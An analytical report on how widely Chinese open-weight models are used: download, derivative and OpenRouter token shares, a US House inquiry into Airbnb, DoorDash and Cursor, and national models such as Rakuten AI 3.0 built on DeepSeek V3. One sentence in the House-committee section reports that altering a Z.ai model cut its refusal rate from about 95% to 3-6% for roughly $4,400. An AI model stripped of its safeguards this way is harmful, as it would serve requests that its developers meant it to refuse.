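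*The ATOM Report* dates Qwen's lead as a base model to June 2024 but attributes most of that month's jump to spam uploads that passed the five-download filter. Llama peaked at 44% two months later, so Qwen's lasting lead must have begun after that. In a separate count reported by The Decoder, Stanford researchers found that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 used Chinese base models. The two counts broadly agree.

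Hugging Face's August 2026 report gives totals rather than monthly shares. According to a passage quoted by Constellation Research, the hub had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 82,506 of Google's, and about 58,000 of Meta's (2.6 times fewer than Qwen's). Google and Meta together therefore had nearly as many as Qwen. Qwen's share of these totals is far below its 69% share in February because the totals include the years when Llama was the usual starting point.

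The totals may also understate Qwen's position. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. When a developer builds on one of these Qwen copies and names Unsloth as the base, the derivative counts toward Unsloth's total rather than Qwen's.

In the first seven months of 2026, developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. According to the Chinese news article *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (凤凰网, 2026), Hugging Face's next report, from 30 November, put the total above 170,000. That fits the earlier pace. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, but it may include derivatives on other platforms.

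The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Many derivatives are student exercises or single experiments, and each adds as much to the derivative count as one that thousands of people use. The count excludes fine-tuned models that companies keep private.

The share is counted by base model, so it is a good sign of whose models developers choose to build on, but not of which country has the skill to adapt them.

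### Tokens on OpenRouter

Served tokens measure actual use more closely than downloads or derivatives, since a model processes tokens only when someone runs it. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten open models that processed the most tokens each month. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by each month's top ten rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

That calculation excludes closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese share is much lower when they are included. Open-weight models processed about a third of all OpenRouter tokens in late 2025, according to Mozilla figures in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), so the Chinese models' 72.7% of open-model tokens was roughly a quarter of all tokens on the service. By mid-2026, open-weight models had passed half of the total. Global Times reported a Chinese newspaper's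 calculation that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of 69 trillion tokens, or just under half, in the week of 3 to 9 August.

Qwen accounts for little of this rise. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens in the monthly top ten, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. That leaves at most 14.4% for Qwen and all other Chinese developers combined. In June the five models with the most tokens came from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent, MiniMax and Meituan, @IT reports, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was sixth. These lists may somewhat understate Qwen's share, because its users are spread over many models and the lists include only the top few. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that their data undercount such developers.

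Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights that it released in December 2025. That share rose from zero to 27.2% of the top-ten tokens by January without a comparable number of downloads. Token share and downloads can differ this much because hardly any of a large model's users download it, and most send requests to a company that hosts it.

Tencent's Hy4 preview, a model with 770 billion weights, is a more recent example. In September 2026, a few weeks after its release, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* listed it at 1.9 trillion OpenRouter tokens a day and only 6,400 downloads. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released two days earlier, had a similar 1.8 trillion tokens a day but 761,400 downloads, about 119 times as many. Hy4 preview's RAM score was 0.06, which on its own would suggest almost no demand for it.

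A popular model's country of origin can be unknown while people are using it. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, one of the June leaders, processed 11 trillion tokens under the name Owl Alpha and was not known to be Meituan's until 30 June. A count by country earlier that month would have had to leave its tokens unassigned.

OpenRouter's data cover only requests that pass through its service, so they leave out people who use a model developer's own app, companies that buy directly from the model developer or a cloud provider, and anyone running a model on their own machines. Its customers are developers who can switch models easily, and a price cut or free trial can move a lot of traffic within weeks. In the exchange on Interconnects, Lambert doubted that OpenRouter was useful for measuring closed models and wanted to see whether it made sense for open ones.

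### How well the measures agree

*The ATOM Report*, published by Lambert and Brand a few months later, argued that the available usage data "is strongly correlated" with downloads and shows the same trends, but it gave no correlation coefficient. The claim holds up well for countries. By early 2026 China led in downloads, new derivatives and open-model tokens, having overtaken the United States in each within about two years.

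The results for individual families are quite different. The table below gives shares of downloads up to March 2026, of new derivatives in February 2026, and of tokens among the top ten open models in January 2026. Where a family's own figure is missing, the cell gives an upper limit, which is the Chinese total minus the shares of the known Chinese families.

| Family | Downloads | New derivatives | OpenRouter tokens |
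|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46% | 69% | At most 14% |
| Llama | 23% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | At most 10% | At most 2% | 31% |

Whether Qwen or DeepSeek ranks higher depends on the measure, probably because each measure counts different users. Someone fine-tuning a model on one or two chips needs a small one, and Qwen offers many. A company that pays per token doesn't have to fit the model on its own machines, so it can choose a large one that performs better. Combining Qwen and DeepSeek hides this difference, because China's share stays the same when a rise in one offsets a fall in the other.

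Downloads and derivatives also overlap because most people who fine-tune a model download it first, so a popular base model gains on both measures. OpenRouter's figures come from a separate group of users, so they are a better check on the other two, although they cover a much narrower part of the market.

Likes on Hugging Face, which users give by clicking a button, are an even weaker sign. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month in 2026, the fastest start of any model on the hub. But The AI Wire notes that in August only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked.

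Downloads of a model can keep growing after paying users have moved on, as Llama's did. Llama's share of the top-ten tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by that August. Its total downloads still rose by about 25 million a month, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026.

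## American companies that run Chinese models

Many users of Chinese models are companies in the United States, the country that makes the strongest models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter carries only part of American AI use, so the share for business as a whole may differ considerably. Unlike the download shares, this figure depends on where the users are.

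### What two House committees found

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began asking American companies about their use of Chinese models. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (select committee on China), collected documents, written answers and briefings from three firms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their joint report on 20 November.

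The home-rental company Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises part of the committees' report, Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Both run on US-based providers' servers, so the messages don't pass through Alibaba's computers. Airbnb has said the vast majority of its AI work uses American models.

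The food-delivery company DoorDash told congressional committees that it had 25 families of Chinese models in "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. All 25 together could therefore have cost as little as $125,000. The count is better evidence of how freely DoorDash's engineers try models than of how much the business depends on them. One known use is code review, where DoorDash sends harder tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. The company said this combination performed better than its earlier setup and cost less.

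The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor and built its own model on a Chinese one.

All three firms told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the "limited flexibility" of closed ones. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but did not calculate what a company spends to host a model itself.

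The price gap depends heavily on which models are compared. ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) lists about 750,000 words of output at $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Fable costs 57 times as much as V4-Pro but about three times as much as Kimi K3. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has a fairer comparison because it uses two models with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost four times as much as Kimi K2.5.

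The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. One figure they cite is China's 41% share of Hugging Face downloads, which doesn't show how many downloaders are American. Their three company examples, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive", are too few to show how common American use is.

The chairmen's main warning compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are even harder to trace, since anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product. DoorDash's answers support only part of the comparison. Replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could move most of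 its other uses almost immediately, much faster than carriers could replace their radio equipment.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They propose a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing what an AI product contains. These measures would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* describes a separate Trump administration plan that would make companies like Airbnb disclose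 their use of Chinese models.

Outside experts disagree about how careful the companies are. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies always to put low costs ahead of security. Uren calls the chairmen's account of the risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that DoorDash treats everything its models produce as untrusted. In one of the most concrete security findings, altering the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3 and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400. That is alarming, but an attacker can download and alter the model whether or not any American company uses it.

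### How Cursor made Composer 2

Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model, in March 2026. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, and the company confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Moonshot had designed the network and pre-trained it. The model has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Anysphere then trained it further in two stages:

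- **More pre-training.** Anysphere continued Moonshot's pre-training on a mix of data that emphasised code. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, explains that models which predicted this text better also did better after the next stage.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised long coding tasks in an environment that closely imitated the real Cursor tool, and training reinforced what worked.

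The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 61.3 on CursorBench, a test that Anysphere wrote from real software problems, some of them in its own code. In outside testing, the next version, Composer 2.5, came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi base, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's own share of the computing at 85%. By these figures, if Moonshot's training of the base took one unit of computing, Cursor added about three units for Composer 2 and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5.

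These shares measure chip use, which is a poor guide to how much of the model's ability came from each company. They leave out the experiments behind Kimi K2.5, and Denain and Wu found that experiments and other development work take up most of a laboratory's research computing. Anysphere did not need to learn how to pre-train a trillion-weight model. Its own training was substantial and shows that it can run large-scale reinforcement learning, a growing part of frontier work, but Composer 2 is not evidence that it could have made the base model.

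Some of the ability Composer 2 gets from its base model may have originally come from American models. OrissaPOST reports that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has accused Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, of running a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale.

National statistics do not capture Composer's connection to Kimi. Anysphere offers Composer only through Cursor and has not published its weights, so Hugging Face's count of Kimi derivatives does not include it. A ranking by developer's headquarters would list it as American.

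Unlike Airbnb and DoorDash, Anysphere had a business arrangement, which Moonshot described in a post quoted by Willison (2026) as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Anysphere has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It has an unusual alternative in the Grok models made by SpaceX, which bought it in August.

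### Where the 80% figure comes from

Journalists and analysts often repeat that 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese models. The figure goes back to Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who spoke to *The Economist* in August 2025. Casado was talking about founders who pitched to the firm and used open-source models, and estimated that about 80% of them were using a Chinese one. Casado later put the share of start-ups that use open models at 20 to 30%, which gives a much lower figure for start-ups as a whole:

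0.8 × 20% = 16%, and 0.8 × 30% = 24%

Later reports repeated the number without the condition. In March 2026, Luong attributed to a partner at the firm "a rough estimate" that 80% of US start-ups use Chinese base models to develop their own versions. The same day, an article titled *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* presented the estimate as a finding about the whole industry.

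Casado's estimate was also an impression from one firm's meetings, and it is more than a year old. Use of Chinese models has grown a lot since then, so the share could now be well above 24%. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests that most American AI start-ups "seem to be" using Chinese weights somewhere in their products. This is also an investor's impression, and it may count start-ups that make only very minor use of Chinese weights.

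### What wide use is worth

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power by spreading broadly useful technologies throughout their economies, even when another country leads in inventing them. His main evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding credits the many ordinary American engineers who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. A century later, Japan led in several electronics industries, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding calls the ability to spread technology this way diffusion capacity, and has found that China is much weaker in it than in innovation.

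On this argument, Airbnb's use of Qwen is good for the United States because an American company gets cheaper customer support, and it matters little who trained the model. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the company can keep using the technology. A company with a copy of the weights can keep running that model, but it has no guarantee of getting the next one.

Luong also thinks use matters, but expects the benefits to go to China through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a company publishes a model, others improve it and publish their versions, and laboratories build on those. For example, ByteDance adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write video captions. In late 2025, the adapted model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face among models with more than 3 billion weights. In the physical loop, factories use small models, collect data from their machines and use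 it to improve the models. Luong argues that American export controls do little to stop this, because small models need far less computing power than training a frontier model does.

The evidence for the digital loop is good within China, where companies publish improved versions of each other's models. American companies contribute less to the loop. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba gets no fee and doesn't see the model's mistakes. Moonshot can read Anysphere's technical report but can't download Composer 2.

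There is less evidence for the physical loop. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong province that used camera data to improve quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The system was useful in that factory, but the loop also depends on the factory's data improving someone's next model, which the example doesn't show. Luong also cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered".

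Figures in the same paper support the view that the strongest models and the computing behind them matter more. Luong lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 training operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, a 33-fold difference. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was as high as $98 billion. Luong replies that extra scale is bringing smaller gains and that industry mostly needs small models.

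A shortage of chips can also limit a model's use. In mid-November 2026 DeepSeek limited free use of its chatbot because it lacked chips and data centres, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill* describes users who lost access to long-running conversations with virtual partners. But people willing to pay could still use DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through more than 40 providers on OpenRouter, DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports. Open weights let a company that is short of chips spread its model, because other companies can run it on their own chips.

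The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) sides with the frontier laboratories, and its reason for doing so also shows why use matters. American companies are spending roughly $700 billion this year on AI infrastructure and need customers to pay for it, and cheap Chinese models take those customers away. A calculation by Anysphere, which sells Composer and so had an interest in the result, shows how this could happen. Anysphere priced building a web browser at just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and at $1,339 with the work split between Composer and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In this example, the American laboratories keep the hard part of the job but lose most of the money.

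The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also warned in a June report that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese government leverage over countries that come to depend on them (CNAS, 2026). In August, a CNAS article argued against both banning Chinese models and doing nothing, and called for direct action against China's developers. Such action could slow the next Chinese models, but it would not affect the weights that American companies already have. For now, the three firms in the House inquiry seem to have gained more from Chinese weights than the Chinese developers have gained from those firms. American laboratories have borne much of the cost in lost sales.

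### American open-weight models

Several groups want American developers to win these users back. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies signed a letter against early restrictions on open weights (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights keep customers from becoming locked into one supplier. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open weights, since it sells chips to anyone who runs a model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the government should prioritise safer American open models so that it doesn't leave the field to China.

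American developers are well behind Chinese ones in open-weight models. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, below six Chinese models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is free to use, reached OpenRouter's top ten in late 2026 with 4.33 trillion tokens in a week, compared with about 100 trillion for DeepSeek. Some American releases also depend partly on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital gives the example of Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained itself but trained further partly on synthetic data from Chinese models.

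Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Many of its likely customers already run Chinese models, so Ergo has to compete with them on price and quality.

A company could use a cheap American model alongside a stronger one, much as DoorDash uses Kimi. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the stronger model costs $1 a task, while the cheap one costs 10 cents and fails 35 tasks out of 100. Running 100 tasks on the cheap model and redoing the 35 failures on the stronger one would cost $10 plus $35, or $45, instead of $100 for the stronger model alone. This works only if the company can tell which answers are wrong, which is often possible with code because programmers can test it. A Chinese model with the same price and failure rate would save just as much, so an American one would have to be cheaper or fail less often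 to persuade the company to switch back on cost alone.

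## Rakuten AI 3.0 and other national models built on foreign weights

Governments also pay for models that start from another country's weights, and the makers don't always name the country. On 17 March 2026 the Japanese online retailer Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a language model that Rakuten (2026) called "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". It has about 700 billion weights, and anyone can download it for free. Within a day, developers found the name of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in one of its files.

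The Japanese government helped pay for the training through the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), a programme run by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research. GENIAC mainly gives developers computing power, and has done so in rounds since February 2024. Rakuten won a place in the third round in July 2025 and first presented the model that December (Rakuten, 2025). In the announcement, a METI official welcomed "the successful development of large scale, efficient AI models".

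### What the configuration file shows

A program that loads a model first reads a small file, config.json, to learn what kind of network to build. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), a Taiwanese article hostile to Rakuten, lists the lines in this file that revealed the model's DeepSeek base. The model type is "deepseek_v3" and the architecture is "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". Like DeepSeek V3, the network has 61 layers and represents each token inside them with 7,168 numbers. On the model's Hugging Face page, Rakuten (2026) gives 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Both figures match DeepSeek V3's, and "about 700 billion" was the total rounded up.

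These lines establish the network's design and size, but not where its weights came from. DeepSeek published the design, so another company could build the same network and train it from scratch, and its file would look the same. Reusing the name is also convenient, because programs that already run DeepSeek V3 can then run the new model unchanged. A company that did copy the weights could rename the model type and leave no trace in the file. Comparing the weights themselves would settle the question, because fine-tuning usually changes them only a little, while two networks trained from different random starting values end up with unrelated weights.

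The other evidence points strongly to DeepSeek's weights. In December, Rakuten said it had developed the model by "leveraging the best models from the open source community". The March announcement repeats the sentence without the word "models". Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026), a Japanese trade report from release day, reports that Rakuten started from a model in the open-source community. Rakuten described its own training as fine-tuning on Japanese data, and it announced the model five months after GENIAC selected the company. Neither announcement claims that Rakuten pre-trained a network of this size itself, which would have been the most impressive thing about the project.

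Homeland Security Newswire treats the configuration file as proof that Rakuten AI 3.0 is based on DeepSeek, but the file alone can't establish that. *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み* (磯野 and 熊谷, 2026), a paper from a Japanese government research institute, goes less far, mentioning press reports that Rakuten may have used a Chinese open-weight model. It criticises loose use of the phrase "domestic AI" for damaging trust in the whole industry.

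A similar case occurred in Saudi Arabia. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) reports that the state-backed company HUMAIN announced HUMAIN M3 on 2 September 2026 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had 428 billion weights with 23 billion active, the same as M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. The person who posted the announcement then confirmed that HUMAIN had started from MiniMax's model.

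### The missing licence

DeepSeek allows others to use V3 commercially and publish modified versions, under certain conditions. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, which relies on Chinese media, says Rakuten's first upload left out DeepSeek's licence. After users complained, Rakuten added a file named NOTICE with the line "Copyright (c) 2023 DeepSeek" and the comment "Add the permission notice". King of Computer Media reports that open-source developers called this "license laundering", because Rakuten had released the model under a different licence, Apache 2.0, without mentioning DeepSeek.

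How serious the omission was depends on which version of V3 Rakuten started from, since DeepSeek has released V3 under two licences. It released the first weights in December 2024 under its own licence, which is reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*. Users complained in mrfakename's Hugging Face thread *License* that this licence obliges anyone who uses the model to enforce a list of restrictions. DeepSeek released a later V3 under the much looser MIT licence, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* noted at the time. The relevant clause of the MIT licence, quoted by ConductAtlas, requires every copy to include the copyright and permission notices.

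Under the MIT licence, Rakuten could release its version on Apache terms as long as it kept DeepSeek's notice. The first upload broke that condition, and the NOTICE file corrected this. World Journal reports the view that Rakuten did nothing strictly illegal, which seems too generous about the first upload. The older licence would also have required Rakuten to pass on its restrictions, so a notice alone would not have been enough. The phrase "permission notice" comes from the MIT text and suggests that Rakuten used a later V3, but the company did not say which version it used. Rakuten had not replied publicly when King of Computer Media published its article on 20 March.

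Rakuten had said that an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B, started from Mistral-7B, and a Japanese AI researcher quoted by King of Computer Media asked why it had become vague this time. One likely reason is DeepSeek's reputation in Japan. The government had warned ministries about the risks of DeepSeek, and Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank had stopped staff from using it. But the worry was that DeepSeek's own service stores personal data in China. That doesn't apply to weights running on Rakuten's servers, so Rakuten could have named DeepSeek and explained the difference.

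Other critics objected to spending Japanese taxpayers' money on a Chinese base model. GENIAC evidently accepted foreign base models, though, since it also funded a model by the Japanese company Abeja that is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire. South Korea's government contest, by contrast, rules out foreign weights.

The Hugging Face page for Rakuten AI 3.0 doesn't list a base model, so a study that traces derivatives through the labels on such pages would credit the model to Japan. In this case the error would be tiny, since the page showed only 81 downloads in a month.

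### What DeepSeek had already paid for

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in a little under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% |

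At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total gives the well-known $5.576 million.

Rakuten's announcements contain no such figure. They mention only that the company trained the model on its own cluster and that GENIAC covered part of the cost. The nearest thing to a price for turning the pre-trained V3 into an assistant is DeepSeek's own post-training, at 5,000 hours or $10,000. Teaching a model more Japanese by continuing its pre-training costs more, and DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate:

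2,664,000 hours ÷ 14.8 trillion tokens = 180,000 hours per trillion tokens

If Rakuten trained on another 200 billion tokens of Japanese and English text, it would need about 36,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 for post-training. The total of 41,000 is 1.5% of what DeepSeek used. With ten times as much text, the total would be 365,000 GPU-hours, or 13%. Rakuten may have needed more if its cluster was less efficient than DeepSeek's, but the cluster would have had to be many times less efficient for the total to match DeepSeek's.

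Training time alone is not a useful measure of capability. Ting Cai, who leads Rakuten's AI work, said in Rakuten Today's *Rakuten’s Open LLM Tops Performance Charts in Japanese* that an earlier Rakuten model took two months to train. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, a far larger model, in the same amount of time.

Rakuten may well have had enough chips to pre-train a model like V3. Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025) reported that Cai had a team of 1,000 and "thousands" of Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 to train V3. Some of Rakuten's chips were presumably running its services. The bigger obstacle is the experimentation before a successful run, which Denain and Wu found to cost far more than the run. DeepSeek gives away the result of that work, so a retailer that wants a good Japanese model has little commercial reason to repeat it.

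### How good the adapted models are in Japanese

Rakuten's fullest published comparison uses Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in areas such as writing, reasoning and coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o marks each answer out of ten. Rakuten published these scores in December 2025:

| Model | Starting point | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Not named | About 700 billion | 8.88 |
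| gpt-4o | From scratch | Not disclosed | 8.67 |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese | Qwen | 32 billion | 8.04 |
| qwen2.5-bakeneko-32b-instruct | Qwen | 32 billion | 8.01 |
| plamo-2.1-prime | From scratch | Not disclosed | 7.85 |
| shisa-v2-llama3.1-405b | Llama | 405 billion | 7.54 |
| Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct-beta | From scratch | 100 billion | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B-Instruct | Llama | 70 billion | 6.51 |

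Four of Rakuten's seven rivals have the base model in their names, so Japanese developers who adapt foreign models often say so plainly.

Rakuten AI 3.0 scored 8.88, more than two points above Rakuten AI 2.0 (6.79), which the company had released ten months earlier. It also beat GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. But the table has no score for DeepSeek V3, the model Rakuten started from, so the results don't show how much Rakuten's training added, and most of the 8.88 could have come from DeepSeek V3.

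Rakuten's cost claim has the same gap. The company said the model cut costs by up to 90% in trials compared with other companies' frontier models. Cost per token depends mostly on the size of the network and how much of it is active, and fine-tuning changes neither. Running an unmodified DeepSeek V3 on the same machines should have cut costs by about as much.

The table is better evidence that adapting existing models works than that Rakuten is good at it. The Japanese companies Stockmark and Preferred Networks, the maker of plamo, pre-trained their own models. Both companies' models scored below two Qwen models of only 32 billion weights that Japanese developers had adapted. This is a single test of chat quality, run by Rakuten, so it can't rank these companies in general. Still, a country that only wanted the best Japanese chatbot for its money would have good reason to start from Qwen.

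When Rakuten released the weights in March, it reported scores on harder tests, including Japanese culture and history, graduate-level reasoning and competition mathematics. King of Computer Media objected that Rakuten had compared its 671-billion-parameter model with Japanese rivals of only 120 billion and 32 billion parameters. The objection is fair, but comparing the model with the unmodified V3 would have been more informative than comparing it with another large model.

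The Japanese company Sakana AI made a more useful comparison, using a model that draws on GENIAC-funded research. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) openly names the model's base as Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-weight model from Nvidia. Sakana started from Nvidia's pre-trained version, which had no post-training, then continued the pre-training and did all the post-training itself. It tested the result against Nvidia's finished version of Nano and against Nemotron 3 Super, which is four times as large. Sakana's model had the highest average score across 25 tests.

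The gains were largest in web research and in answering questions about long documents, and small on questions the model had to answer from memory. This is expected, because a model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, and later training on far less text adds mostly skills and habits. A company that adapts a model therefore inherits much of the knowledge, and many of the gaps, that came from the original developer's data.

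A national model built on foreign weights can inherit political content from them. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) tested Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that some still gave answers in line with Chinese political correctness. Japanese users suspected the same of Rakuten AI 3.0, according to World Journal, because it mentioned China's claim to the Senkaku islands alongside Japan's position and listed Japanese war crimes such as those of Unit 731. Those answers are weak evidence, since China does claim the islands, Unit 731 did exist, and a model trained anywhere could have said so.

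### Counting national models

Rakuten AI 3.0 is one of many government-backed projects that aim to make countries outside the United States and China more self-reliant in AI. CNAS, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of these projects. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026) counts 184 in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Most are data centres and other infrastructure. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts the number of model projects at about 63.

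CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) has a low bar for entry. A project needs documented government support and an explicit national purpose. If a model project's budget is public, the government must have contributed at least $250,000. At $2 per GPU hour, that would buy 125,000 hours, less than 5% of what DeepSeek used for V3. Inclusion in the index shows that a government is trying, but does not measure how capable the model is.

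Of the roughly 63 model projects CNAS counts, 25 disclose that they start from an existing model, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. CNAS counts 21 that train from scratch. In August it put the from-scratch share at "about 40 percent", but 21 of 63 is 33%.

The likeliest explanation is that some projects do both. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by one of the index's three authors, Pablo Chavez, breaks down the 50 model projects that the index had in January. Seventeen trained only from scratch, 19 started from an existing model, 4 did both, and 10 did not disclose their approach. There are two ways to get from these numbers to about 40%:

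- If the 21 projects in June are the ones that train only from scratch, adding 4 that do both gives 25 of 63, or 40%.
- If the 21 already include the 4 that do both, as 17 + 4 did in January, the 40% must be left over from the earlier edition, when 21 of 50 was 42%.

The first reading fits better, because CNAS describes the number of from-scratch projects as a new high, and on the second reading that number would not have grown in the first half of 2026. This is an inference, since CNAS doesn't publish the calculation.

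Between 17 and 21 projects, more than a quarter of the total, disclose neither a base model nor training from scratch. The index uses the label "Base: Not specified" for adapted models whose makers won't name the base. A developer that trained a model from scratch would have good reason to mention it, so most of these projects are probably adaptations. If so, the share trained from scratch is closer to 40% than to the roughly 50% found when these projects are excluded.

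### Why Llama leads here and Qwen leads on the hub

Qwen had 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 and Llama had 11%. But Llama comes first in the CNAS index, where Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second and three-fifths of the foreign base models are American.

Much of the difference comes from timing. The hub figure covers one month, while the index counts every project since December 2022 and removes none. Many of these governments chose a base model when Llama was the obvious choice. Taiwan's TAIDE, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT all use it. Chavez counted 14 uses of Llama in January, and the June edition also has 14, so Llama's lead comes from older decisions.

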